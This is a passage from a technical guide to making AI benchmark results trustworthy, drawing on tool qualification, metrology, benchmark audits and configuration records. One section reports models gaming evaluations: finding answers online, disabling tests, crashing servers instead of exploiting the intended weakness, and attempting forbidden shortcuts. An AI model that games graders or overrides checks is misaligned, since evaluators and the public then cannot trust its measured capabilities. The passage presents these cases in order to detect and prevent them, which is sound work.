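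An engineer first determines the tool impact (TI). It is TI1 if there is a good argument that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or cause one to be missed, and TI2 otherwise. The engineer then rates tool error detection (TD), the confidence that a malfunction's wrong output will be prevented or caught. High confidence gives TD1, medium TD2, and anything less TD3. If in doubt, the engineer chooses the more cautious class.

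Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL), where a higher number means that the tool needs more evidence:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: relying on experience with the tool, assessing its development process, validating it, or using a tool developed to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most hazardous vehicle functions, the standard recommends the last two most strongly.

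In aviation, the standard for airborne software, DO-178C, determines which qualification level a tool needs. A separate document, DO-330, specifies the work for each level, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. A code generator whose output flies on the aircraft can insert an error, so it needs TQL-1 when the software is of the most critical kind. A testing tool that can only miss an error needs TQL-5. If engineers also use the testing tool's results to justify skipping another check, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical kinds of software. A tool doesn't need qualification if people verify its output.

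The rule about leaving out other checks is relevant to AI developers. A harness that measures a dangerous capability resembles a testing tool, because it typically fails by missing something. If a developer cancels a planned test by human experts because of a low score, a fault in the harness does more damage, so the developer needs stronger evidence that the harness works.

### Classifying an evaluation harness

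ISO 26262 wasn't written for AI evaluations, but its method can be applied by analogy, with the AI model in place of the vehicle.

The first step is to describe how the harness will be used. Suppose a developer runs the 484 coding items before each release and adds safeguards if the model scores 50% or more. The classification applies only to this use, so the same harness might be classified differently if it only supplied figures for a newsletter.

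**Step 2** is to list the possible malfunctions. The harness might drop some items from the results, cut off long answers, or fail to pass on the setting for how much the model should reason. A real list would be much longer.

The third step is to determine the tool impact. If a malfunction lowers a score from 52% to 48%, the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards, so the harness is TI2. TI1 could be justified for the newsletter, because no safety decision depends on the score.

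**Step 4: determine the chance of detection.** The answer depends on the checks that the developer already carries out.

| Malfunction | Existing check | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items missing from the results | the program stops unless it finds 484 results | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Long answers cut off | an engineer reads 20 random transcripts | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Reasoning setting lost | none | TD3 | TCL3 |

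The developer has to argue for the class in the middle row, because ISO 26262 gives no percentages for "medium" or "high". If 5% of answers are cut off, a random sample of 20 transcripts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The engineer also has to recognise a cut-off answer on seeing it.

**Step 5: take the highest level.** The lost setting puts the harness at TCL3.

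**Step 6 is to qualify the harness or improve detection.** Under ISO 26262, experience from earlier use counts only for the version in question, so it is weak evidence for a harness that changes every week. Validation is more convincing but has to be repeated as the harness changes. Adding a check may take less work. Before each evaluation, the developer could send a few hard problems at the lowest and highest reasoning settings and compare how many tokens the model uses. If that gives high confidence of catching a lost setting, the third row moves to TCL1. With 60 transcripts, the second row might also move to TCL1, and then the harness would need no qualification for these three malfunctions.

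The added check must not share the fault it is meant to detect. If the provider ignores the reasoning setting, for example, a second harness using the same endpoint would produce the same error as the first.

The analogy has weaknesses. A carmaker usually tests the finished vehicle and can catch errors then, whereas an AI developer may have no later test for a dangerous capability. The method also covers only the malfunctions that somebody thought of. Tool qualification would not have exposed the unfair tests in the pylint example, because a harness can work perfectly while running a bad task.

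### Testing software against certified answers

One way to validate a program is to run it on data whose correct answers are known. NIST's Statistical Reference Datasets provide such data for statistical software. NIST computed the certified values for means, standard deviations and straight-line fits using far more digits than ordinary software does, and rounded only at the end.

One of the easiest datasets has three numbers: 10,000,001, 10,000,002 and 10,000,003. Their standard deviation is exactly 1. A common shortcut for computing it starts from

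(sum of squares) − (square of the sum) / 3.

The two terms are 300,000,120,000,014 and 300,000,120,000,012. Their difference is 2, and dividing it by 2 (one less than the number of values) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1. A program that keeps only ten significant digits stores both terms as 3.000001200 × 10¹⁴, so it reports a standard deviation of 0. If it subtracts the mean first, it works with −1, 0 and 1 and gets the correct answer. Both methods are algebraically correct and agree on small numbers such as 1, 2 and 3, so a casual test would not reveal the problem.

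PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, runs an online service of this kind called TraCIM. Among other things, it tests the software in coordinate measuring machines, which touch a manufactured part at many points and calculate the circle or cylinder that fits them best. The software under test requests a set of points from PTB's server, calculates the fit and sends it back. The server compares the result with its reference solution, and if the deviations are small enough, PTB issues a certificate. The reference solution stays on the server until then, whereas NIST's answers are public, so a careless vendor could tune a program to those datasets alone.

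A tester can produce a reference answer without a better program by choosing the answer first and building data to match it. For example, the line y = 1 + 2x has y values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding errors of +1, −1, −1 and +1 changes the values to 2, 2, 4 and 8. The errors sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by x, which are the two conditions for a least-squares fit. The best-fitting line through the new values is therefore still y = 1 + 2x, and any program that reports a different line is wrong.

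Evaluators can use this method to test the averages and error bars that their analysis code computes. It doesn't work for a grader's verdict on an essay, because nobody can derive the right answer by algebra.

### Software identification in legal metrology

A program's test results give no assurance about a different program with the same name. Legal metrology, the law on measuring instruments used in trade, has to deal with this problem in shop scales, fuel pumps and electricity meters. The International Organization of Legal Metrology sets out general software requirements in its document D 31. WELMEC, a European association of legal metrology authorities, gives more detailed guidance in its guide 7.2.

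Both require an identifier for the legally relevant software, meaning the part that affects the measurement or its protection. The identifier must be inseparable from the software, and the instrument must be able to show it. One solution is a checksum, a short code calculated from the program file that will almost certainly change if the file changes even slightly. An inspector can compare the identifier shown by a fuel pump with the one in the approval certificate.

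A manufacturer that keeps the legally relevant part of the software separate from the rest can change the advertisements on a fuel pump's screen without a new approval, as long as the advertising software cannot affect the price or the volume. D 31 also distinguishes two ways of updating the legally relevant part. After a verified update, someone must check the instrument before it returns to legal use. In a traced update, the instrument itself checks that the new software is authentic and intact, and logs the change.

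The separation is harder to make in an AI evaluation. Prompts and grading code obviously belong to the relevant part, but so do memory limits, because Anthropic's engineers found that more generous resources raised a model's success rate. A checksum covers only files that the evaluator holds, so it can't detect a provider's changes to a hosted model or the software that serves it.

### Whether software needs recalibration

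Wrenches need regular calibration because their springs weaken and their parts wear. Software can also need to be validated again, even though a program file does not change with age.

If a program's code, libraries, operating system and computer stay the same, and it uses no outside service, repeating a deterministic test should give the same result, barring a hardware fault. Industrial rules partly reflect this. ISO 13485 ties revalidation of measuring software to changes rather than dates. The 2008 and 2009 editions of NQA-1 require new tests after someone installs a program on a different computer or significantly changes the operating system.

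Those editions also require periodic checks of programs whose performance could suffer from program errors, data errors, hardware failures or instrument drift. The 2017 edition moves its requirements for testing programs to a separate part on software.

The argument fails when "the program" includes more than the evaluator's own code. A scoring script that contains `round(62.5)` gives 63 in Python 2 and 62 in Python 3, because Python 3 rounds halves to the nearest even number. A published score can therefore change by a point even if the script stays the same. Automatic updates to libraries and operating systems can cause similar unexpected changes.

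Validation can also go out of date because the use changes. Suppose an evaluator validated a 30-minute time limit with models that needed at most ten minutes per task. A newer model that reasons for 40 minutes on long tasks will fail all of them, even though the harness has not changed. ISO 13485 covers such cases because its revalidation requirement includes changes to a program's application.

Validating software once, and again after each change, is enough for components the evaluator controls, because the evaluator can fix the version of every library and rerun the tests before an upgrade. It isn't enough for a hosted component, because the provider may change it without notice. The readings can then shift while the component's name and address stay the same, which is drift even though nothing has worn out. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory remains responsible for equipment outside its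 permanent control, so it cannot simply leave validation to the provider.

Hosted components therefore need scheduled checks, much like the wrench. If a weekly check catches a change, at most a week of results is in doubt, compared with up to 13 weeks for a quarterly check.

However, the checks need enough items to detect a change. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 items, its score has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two such runs has a standard error of 5.7 points. A real drop of five points would not stand out. The evaluator can use a much more sensitive test for components that always give the same output for the same input. For example, they can rerun such a grading program on stored model outputs, and a single different verdict shows that something has changed.

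A provider may also withdraw a hosted component before anyone has rechecked it. Like a plant that has lost a wrench, the evaluator then has to decide which earlier results are still valid without being able to test the instrument that produced them.

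## Checking the tasks and the scoring code

Before testing any model, evaluators can find many impossible tasks and faulty graders by submitting work whose correct verdict they already know. Chemists do something similar when they test water for lead. They also run the test on a sample that contains lead (a positive control), where it must detect lead, and on a sample of pure water (a negative control), where it must not.

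### Four controls on one small task

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model starts with a file in which the function always returns 0, and hidden tests compare the function's results with an answer key. An evaluator can run four controls on this task.

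| Control | Correct verdict | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | the key gives 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 9, but the median is 2.5 |
| Empty attempt, which leaves the file as it was | fail | the only test list is −1, 0, 1, whose median happens to be 0 |
| Valid alternative solution | pass | the grader compares text and rejects "2.0" because the key has "2" |
| Agent that seeks only the score | fail | the tests reuse the examples in the prompt, so a function that merely stores those answers passes |

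Running the reference solution also tests the sandbox, since the solution will fail if a library is missing or the time limit is too short. But it is a weak control if the task's author produced the answer key by running the same solution, because any mistake in the solution will also be in the key and the two will still match. Someone else has to work out the answers independently to catch such mistakes.

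Valid alternative solutions are harder to supply, because an author's second solution tends to repeat choices made in the first. The pylint task described earlier has a working reference solution, and the task's fault only shows when someone solves it without using the name `get_annotation`.

All four controls can produce the expected results even when a task's tests are too lenient. For example, if every list in the hidden tests has an odd length, a function that ignores the rule for lists of even length will pass. Evaluators can catch this by testing deliberately faulty solutions, each containing a mistake that a reasonable programmer might make.

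### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned such checks into a list for benchmarks that test agents. The list requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested, and that the outcome check passes an attempt if and only if the attempt solved the task. A third part covers reporting. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid outcome checks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

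One of the ten, τ-bench, tests agents as customer-service assistants and shows why the empty attempt is worth running. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. On these tasks, the grader only checks that nothing has changed, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers should therefore compare airline scores with 38% rather than zero.

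KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, gave a score that was too low. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered a leading agent's score on them by 28 points. The reference solutions for those tasks may have worked on the day of release, so an evaluator whose tasks depend on outside websites has to rerun the controls regularly.

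The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, the hard tasks may have a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack, because they could reach the target without attacking anything. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

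A benchmark's total on the checklist is a poor measure of how wrong its scores are, because each satisfied item earns one point however serious the fault it rules out. In SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, a single flaw that gave agents access to the tests let them score 100% without solving any task. Developers can still use the checklist to find gaps in their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific results, assessed itself against each part of the checklist and named the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. It also has a separate agent compute every score, using test data that the tested agent cannot access.

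### Scores without solutions

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published what amounts to the fourth control on a large scale. They built an agent designed only to score highly and ran it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

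The researchers blame a lack of isolation, meaning that an agent under test could read or influence something the verdict depended on. The remedy is to compute the verdict somewhere the agent cannot access, from evidence it cannot alter. Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stage in which software engineers would normally settle such questions.

The experiment proves that a high score on these benchmarks is possible without the ability they are meant to measure, but only the transcripts can show whether models earned their published scores this way. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search past transcripts at CAISI. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination,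 where the model finds the answer during the test, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring code without doing the intended work.

The rates CAISI found were mostly low, though all of them are lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, models succeeded by finding answers online in 0.3% of logs, with three cases involving GPT-5 and one involving o3, an older OpenAI model. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks in 0.2%. But on an internal benchmark called CVE-Bench, in 4.8% of logs, models crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

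Other evaluators have found much higher rates. Buntz cites METR's 2025 finding that models gamed the score in every attempt at certain research tasks where they could see the scoring function. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another benchmark or for a newer model.

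CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of 60 has only a 16% chance of including one of them, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 1,000. Most teams can't read that many, which is the reason to have a model search the transcripts and people check what it finds.

Whether an action is cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues revised, lists putting a server out of service as a permitted attack goal, but CAISI counted it as cheating because its tasks were meant to test the use of a particular vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend stating the rules in the prompt. The evaluator's written procedure should specify how runs that break the rules count in the result.

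### Three audits of answer keys

Controls are easiest to add while a benchmark is being built. Evaluators can still audit the tasks and answer keys of benchmarks already in use. Three large audits in 2026 found far more faults than earlier checks of the same benchmarks had.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Size of the set | 500 | 731 (public part) | 350 |
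| Items under close review | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 flagged by an automated filter | the whole set |
| Reviewers | at least six engineers per item, and a second team for any issue they raised | AI agents with a final human judgment; separately, five engineers per item | an AI-assisted review, then people |
| Faulty items | 82 (59.4% of the 138) | agents: 200 (27.4% of the 731); engineers: 249 (34.1%) | 147 (42% of the 350) |

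The percentages have different bases. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified applies only to the items o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other 362 items in this audit.

OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 items had tests that required particular details of the code, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. For example, the developers of SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, had fixed three bugs in one function at once. The hidden tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one, so a model that does exactly what the description asks will fail. Three engineers had reviewed every item before publication, but their reviews had not been enough to expose these flaws. The later reviewers concentrated on tasks that a strong model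 had repeatedly failed.

For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked the engineers to judge each task themselves before they saw the AI analysis, which should have made them less likely to copy its mistakes. The engineers were stricter than the agents, especially about lenient tests. That was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the agents' total and the engineers'. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only in February.

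A model can pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memorization could all have helped.

### How wrong FrontierMath was

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI raised its estimate of the error rate each time it examined the problems more closely. The estimate was 7% at the original release. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed 10%, to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected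 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the problems.

The low early estimate of errors affected what Epoch AI concluded about models. In October 2025 it estimated that all the models it had tried, run repeatedly, would together solve at most 70% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the set. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors and the other 20 to problems that were too hard for the models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could have accounted for all 30 points.

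Errors can survive even in published examples. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the formula in the first public FrontierMath problem made no sense as written, and that apparently nobody had reported it before one reader did. The problem's author confirmed the mistake in the discussion. In another public problem, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the answer key matched the question the author had intended.

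It is harder to establish how much the corrections raised scores, because a fair comparison needs the same model on both versions. Epoch AI reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest part. For the corrected set, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* cites Epoch AI's figure of 88% for Claude Fable 5, a newer model. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, gives GPT-5.5 about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, but it took these figures from different secondary sources.

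Digital Applied attributes most of that rise to the corrections. GPT-5.5's 35.4% on the old version is 17 of 48 private problems, and its 72.5% on the new version is about 30 of 41. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4. Even if GPT-5.5 newly solved all 12 and kept its 17 earlier passes, it would have only 29 correct answers. The corrections may well explain most of the rise, but they could explain nearly all of it only if the model solved every corrected problem. Different settings or ordinary variation between runs probably contributed too.

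### Whether auditing failures inflates the correction

An auditor who looks mainly at failed items will find correct answers that the grader rejected but miss wrong answers that it accepted. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects 10 of those 60 and wrongly accepts 8 of the other 40, so the score is 50 + 8 = 58. An auditor who checks only the 42 failures finds the 10 wrong rejections and raises the score to 68, which is 8 points too high, whereas the original score was 2 points too low. Deleting those 10 items instead gives 58 out of 90, or 64%, which is also too high.

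The audit of SWE-bench Verified had this design. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found wrong passes on that benchmark, with incorrect patches passing on 5.2% of its tasks. But OpenAI used the audit as grounds for abandoning the benchmark and did not publish corrected scores that the bias could have inflated. The bias would inflate scores if someone now rescored models on SWE-bench Verified using only the faults from this audit.

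For SWE-Bench Pro the risk is smaller, because the filter and the reviewers also looked for lenient tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is much lower than OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient. Without the items that reviewers mainly labelled as lenient, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% for the agents and 25% for the engineers, close to the top of the post's range. One person's audit is limited evidence, but it gives no sign that OpenAI greatly exaggerated the problem.

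Some of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag may also be broken. OpenAI could estimate how many with little effort by having engineers review a random sample. If they reviewed 45 tasks and found 3 broken, the best estimate would be that about 30 of the 445 are broken. Reviewing a sample of the answers that the grader passed would also show how often it accepts wrong answers.

Correcting errors in FrontierMath's answer key should raise models' scores substantially. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a wrong answer hardly ever matches the key by luck, and the main effect of a faulty key is that correct answers are marked wrong. An AI-assisted audit can still miss some errors, because an AI reviewer is unlikely to flag a wrong key if it makes the same mistake.

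Evaluators can also introduce selection bias when they rerun only some models. In January 2026, before the full audit, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade stored answers. The other was in the problem statement, so models needed a new attempt, but Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10%. Two of them solved the corrected problem and gained about 2 points each. The weaker models had no chance to gain, although few would have solved a problem this hard.

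### Items that a model has already seen

A task can pass every control and still measure memory if the task and its solution were in the model's training data. This is usually called contamination. It differs from what CAISI calls solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer during the test. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A sandbox as isolated as Epoch AI's prevents solution contamination, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

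OpenAI looked for memorised items in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the task, the developers' repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and a second checked the most serious cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the repair or the wording of the task for at least some items. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word.

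Questioning a model can show that it remembers a task, but not how many points it gained from memory. Faulty tasks offer a more direct clue, because a task that nobody can solve from its description works as a negative control for memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. Faulty tests thus add to the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that unfairly reject other models' solutions.

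A benchmark's publisher can also withhold some items and compare scores on those with scores on the rest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. However, with only 53 withheld problems, the difference for Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of 10 points.

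Other precautions depend on the companies that train models. OpenAI recommends protecting published datasets with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that let developers find the files and leave them out of training data. A canary string has no effect if a developer doesn't filter for it or if somebody copies the task without it.

Evaluators can use dates to correct for contamination afterwards. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Nobody had published a solution to any of them by August 2026, which rules out memorised solutions for every model trained only on older data. If a model's training data is more recent, Epoch AI can leave out the problems that people or models had solved by the time the data ends, and compare all models on the rest. However, leaving out problems makes each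 remaining one count for more. Once half of the problems have been left out, each remaining problem counts for 2.9 percentage points of the score instead of 1.5.

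## Recording the exact version of everything that affects a score

Two people can run the same valid tasks on the same model and get different scores because their prompts, software or computers differ. Unless both recorded what they used, nobody can work out which difference changed the scores. A configuration record, made at the time of the run, lists the exact version or value of everything that can affect the score. It should be detailed enough for someone else to set up the same run.

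### The fields of a configuration record

Software and data files need precise identifiers. A hash is a checksum that identifies a file, like the one that identifies the software in a fuel pump. A commit is a saved state of a program's source code and has its own identifier. The invented entries below show what a record could contain for the 484 coding items described earlier.

| Field | Example entry | A change it would expose |
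|---|---|---|
| Task set | 484 items, hash 7c1e… | someone rewrote an unclear bug report |
| Prompt templates | one file, hash 90ab… | the sentence about the token budget is missing |
| Harness | commit 4b92d0e | failed requests now get five retries instead of three |
| Scaffold | version 2.1, command line and editor | the model has gained a search tool |
| Container and computing limits | image hash e55f…, 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB maximum, 60 minutes | the memory limit is lower |
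| Model snapshot | a name that includes the version's date | the old name now leads to a newer model |
| Provider | company and type of interface | another company serves a compressed copy |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | temperature 1.0, effort "high", up to 64,000 tokens | a default value is different |
| Grader | hash of the hidden tests, or the snapshot, prompt and settings of a grading model | a provider has updated the grading model |
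| Analysis code | commit 1d07c3a, with the rule for errors | error messages now count as failures |

A hash shows that a file has changed but not what changed, so the evaluator has to keep the files as well. Epoch AI publishes task definitions that it describes as "extremely close" to the code it ran. Readers can use these definitions to learn how an evaluation works, but they would need the exact code to find the cause of a small difference between two scores.

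A dated model name is safer to record than a general one. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* uses configuration names such as `openai-gpt-5-4-2026-03-05`, so a later version of GPT-5.4 would need a new name.

Evaluators should record what the model received as well as what they requested. In Epoch AI's comparison, some providers cut answers off below the token limit they advertised, even when the request set a higher limit. A record of the request alone would contain the wrong limit. Recording the length of each answer and the reason it ended would reveal the problem.

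*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026) recommends storing the model version, provider, code commit and all relevant settings with the full logs. It also recommends labelling each log with its purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one.

Published results rarely include this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers none. Their database relies largely on automatic extraction, so some settings that developers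 disclosed elsewhere may count as missing.

### Version numbers for evaluations

Semantic versioning, a convention from software development, gives each release three numbers. The International Network applies it to evaluations. The first number (major) goes up for significant changes to the design, the second (minor) for additions or adjustments, and the third (patch) for bug fixes.

Suppose an evaluator releases the 484 coding items as version 1.0.0.

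- **Patch, 1.0.1:** the scoring program crashed on answers that contained accented letters, and the evaluator fixes it.
- **Minor, 1.1.0:** the evaluator adds 20 items.
- **Major, 2.0.0:** the model gets three attempts at each item instead of one, and one success is enough.

These version numbers classify changes by kind, not by their effect on scores. If the crash had turned 15 correct answers into failures, the patch raises the score by 3.1 points. The minor change can also shift a score. A model that passed 387 of the original 484 items scored 80.0%, but if it passes only 5 of the 20 new items, its score falls to 77.8%.

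The evaluator should state separately, for each version, whether its scores can be compared with older ones, because version numbers in ordinary software mainly show whether a new release will still work with programmers' own code. After the patch, the evaluator can grade stored answers with both versions and publish the difference. After the minor change, they can report the score on the original 484 items separately. After a change that affects what the model does, such as METR's move to another harness, they usually need to have the model attempt the tasks again.

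### How much the settings matter

The prompt may matter little on tests with a simple format, such as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI found that four popular evaluation programs used different prompts or default temperatures for it. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next token.) When Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw a similar spread with the settings unchanged, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents the range as an effect of configuration.

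The scaffold has a much larger effect on agent tasks, with differences of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, as described earlier. The interface can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap on τ-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one. MiniMax is reporting on its own product, but the standard interface could produce lower scores if it doesn't support every feature a model relies on.

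The largest score differences Epoch AI found came from the choice of provider. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart, the open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond at Together and through Fireworks's own interface, but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud. The latter two were among the providers that returned empty or cut-off answers, and this comparison counted technical errors as failures. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the service was unreliable, but weak evidence that the model reasoned worse there.

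A record of computing limits can look complete and still omit a setting that affects the score. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, although it used the recommended resources for each task. A container system has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees to a program and the maximum at which it stops the program. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's system allowed such spikes. A record that lists only "4 GB" could describe either arrangement, so Anthropic recommends specifying both numbers.

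Memory limits can also favour one model over another. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a large set of statistics packages and run out of memory under a tight limit. Others write the calculation themselves and need much less memory. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench scores. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched.

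### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are a harder case, because it documented both configurations and still got very different scores. The widely quoted pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, also combines two levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize published the scores for every level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
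| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The same confusion may explain a change in OpenAI's announcement. According to TNW, a draft for journalists gave the score as 98.6%, and the published post gave it as 99.99%. The first figure matches the adapter run at "max" effort and the second is close to the run at "high", so OpenAI probably switched from reporting the "max" run to reporting the "high" one.

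Part of the gap between the harnesses comes from how the benchmark awards credit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, bases credit for a level on the square of the player's efficiency. A model that solves a level in 20 actions, when the human baseline is 10, gets (10/20)² = 25% of the credit. The evaluator also stops a model after five times the human number of actions. With the Standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after each action and may have to work out the game again. Extra actions then reduce its credit even on levels it completes, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

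One could interpret both scores as measurements of Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games, with the Standard harness underestimating it. ARC Prize's testing policy gives this interpretation some support because it aims to give humans and machines the same test. Human players remember why they made their last move, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and brief notes, not the plans behind them, and that it lost the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

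ARC Prize's original case against harnesses doesn't apply well to the Provider Adapter either. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* excluded harnesses from official scores, mainly because people could build knowledge of the games into them. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations, by contrast, are general features. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that the best general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the companies' own services.

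If the harnesses measured the same quantity, it should be possible to convert scores from one to the other, as with the thermometer and its reference baths, but no single factor works. OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9, and the same factor would raise Astra's 62.7% to about 180%. A more complicated formula can't be worked out from Astra's results, because the adapter scores are all close to 100% and ARC Prize uses single runs.

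These are better treated as two quantities. One is the credit a model earns with a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and the other is the credit it earns with its provider's memory features. The adapter result is stronger evidence about whether Astra can learn these games as efficiently as people, since a failure with the Standard harness may only reflect the lost reasoning. The right comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, because both scores come from the Standard harness.

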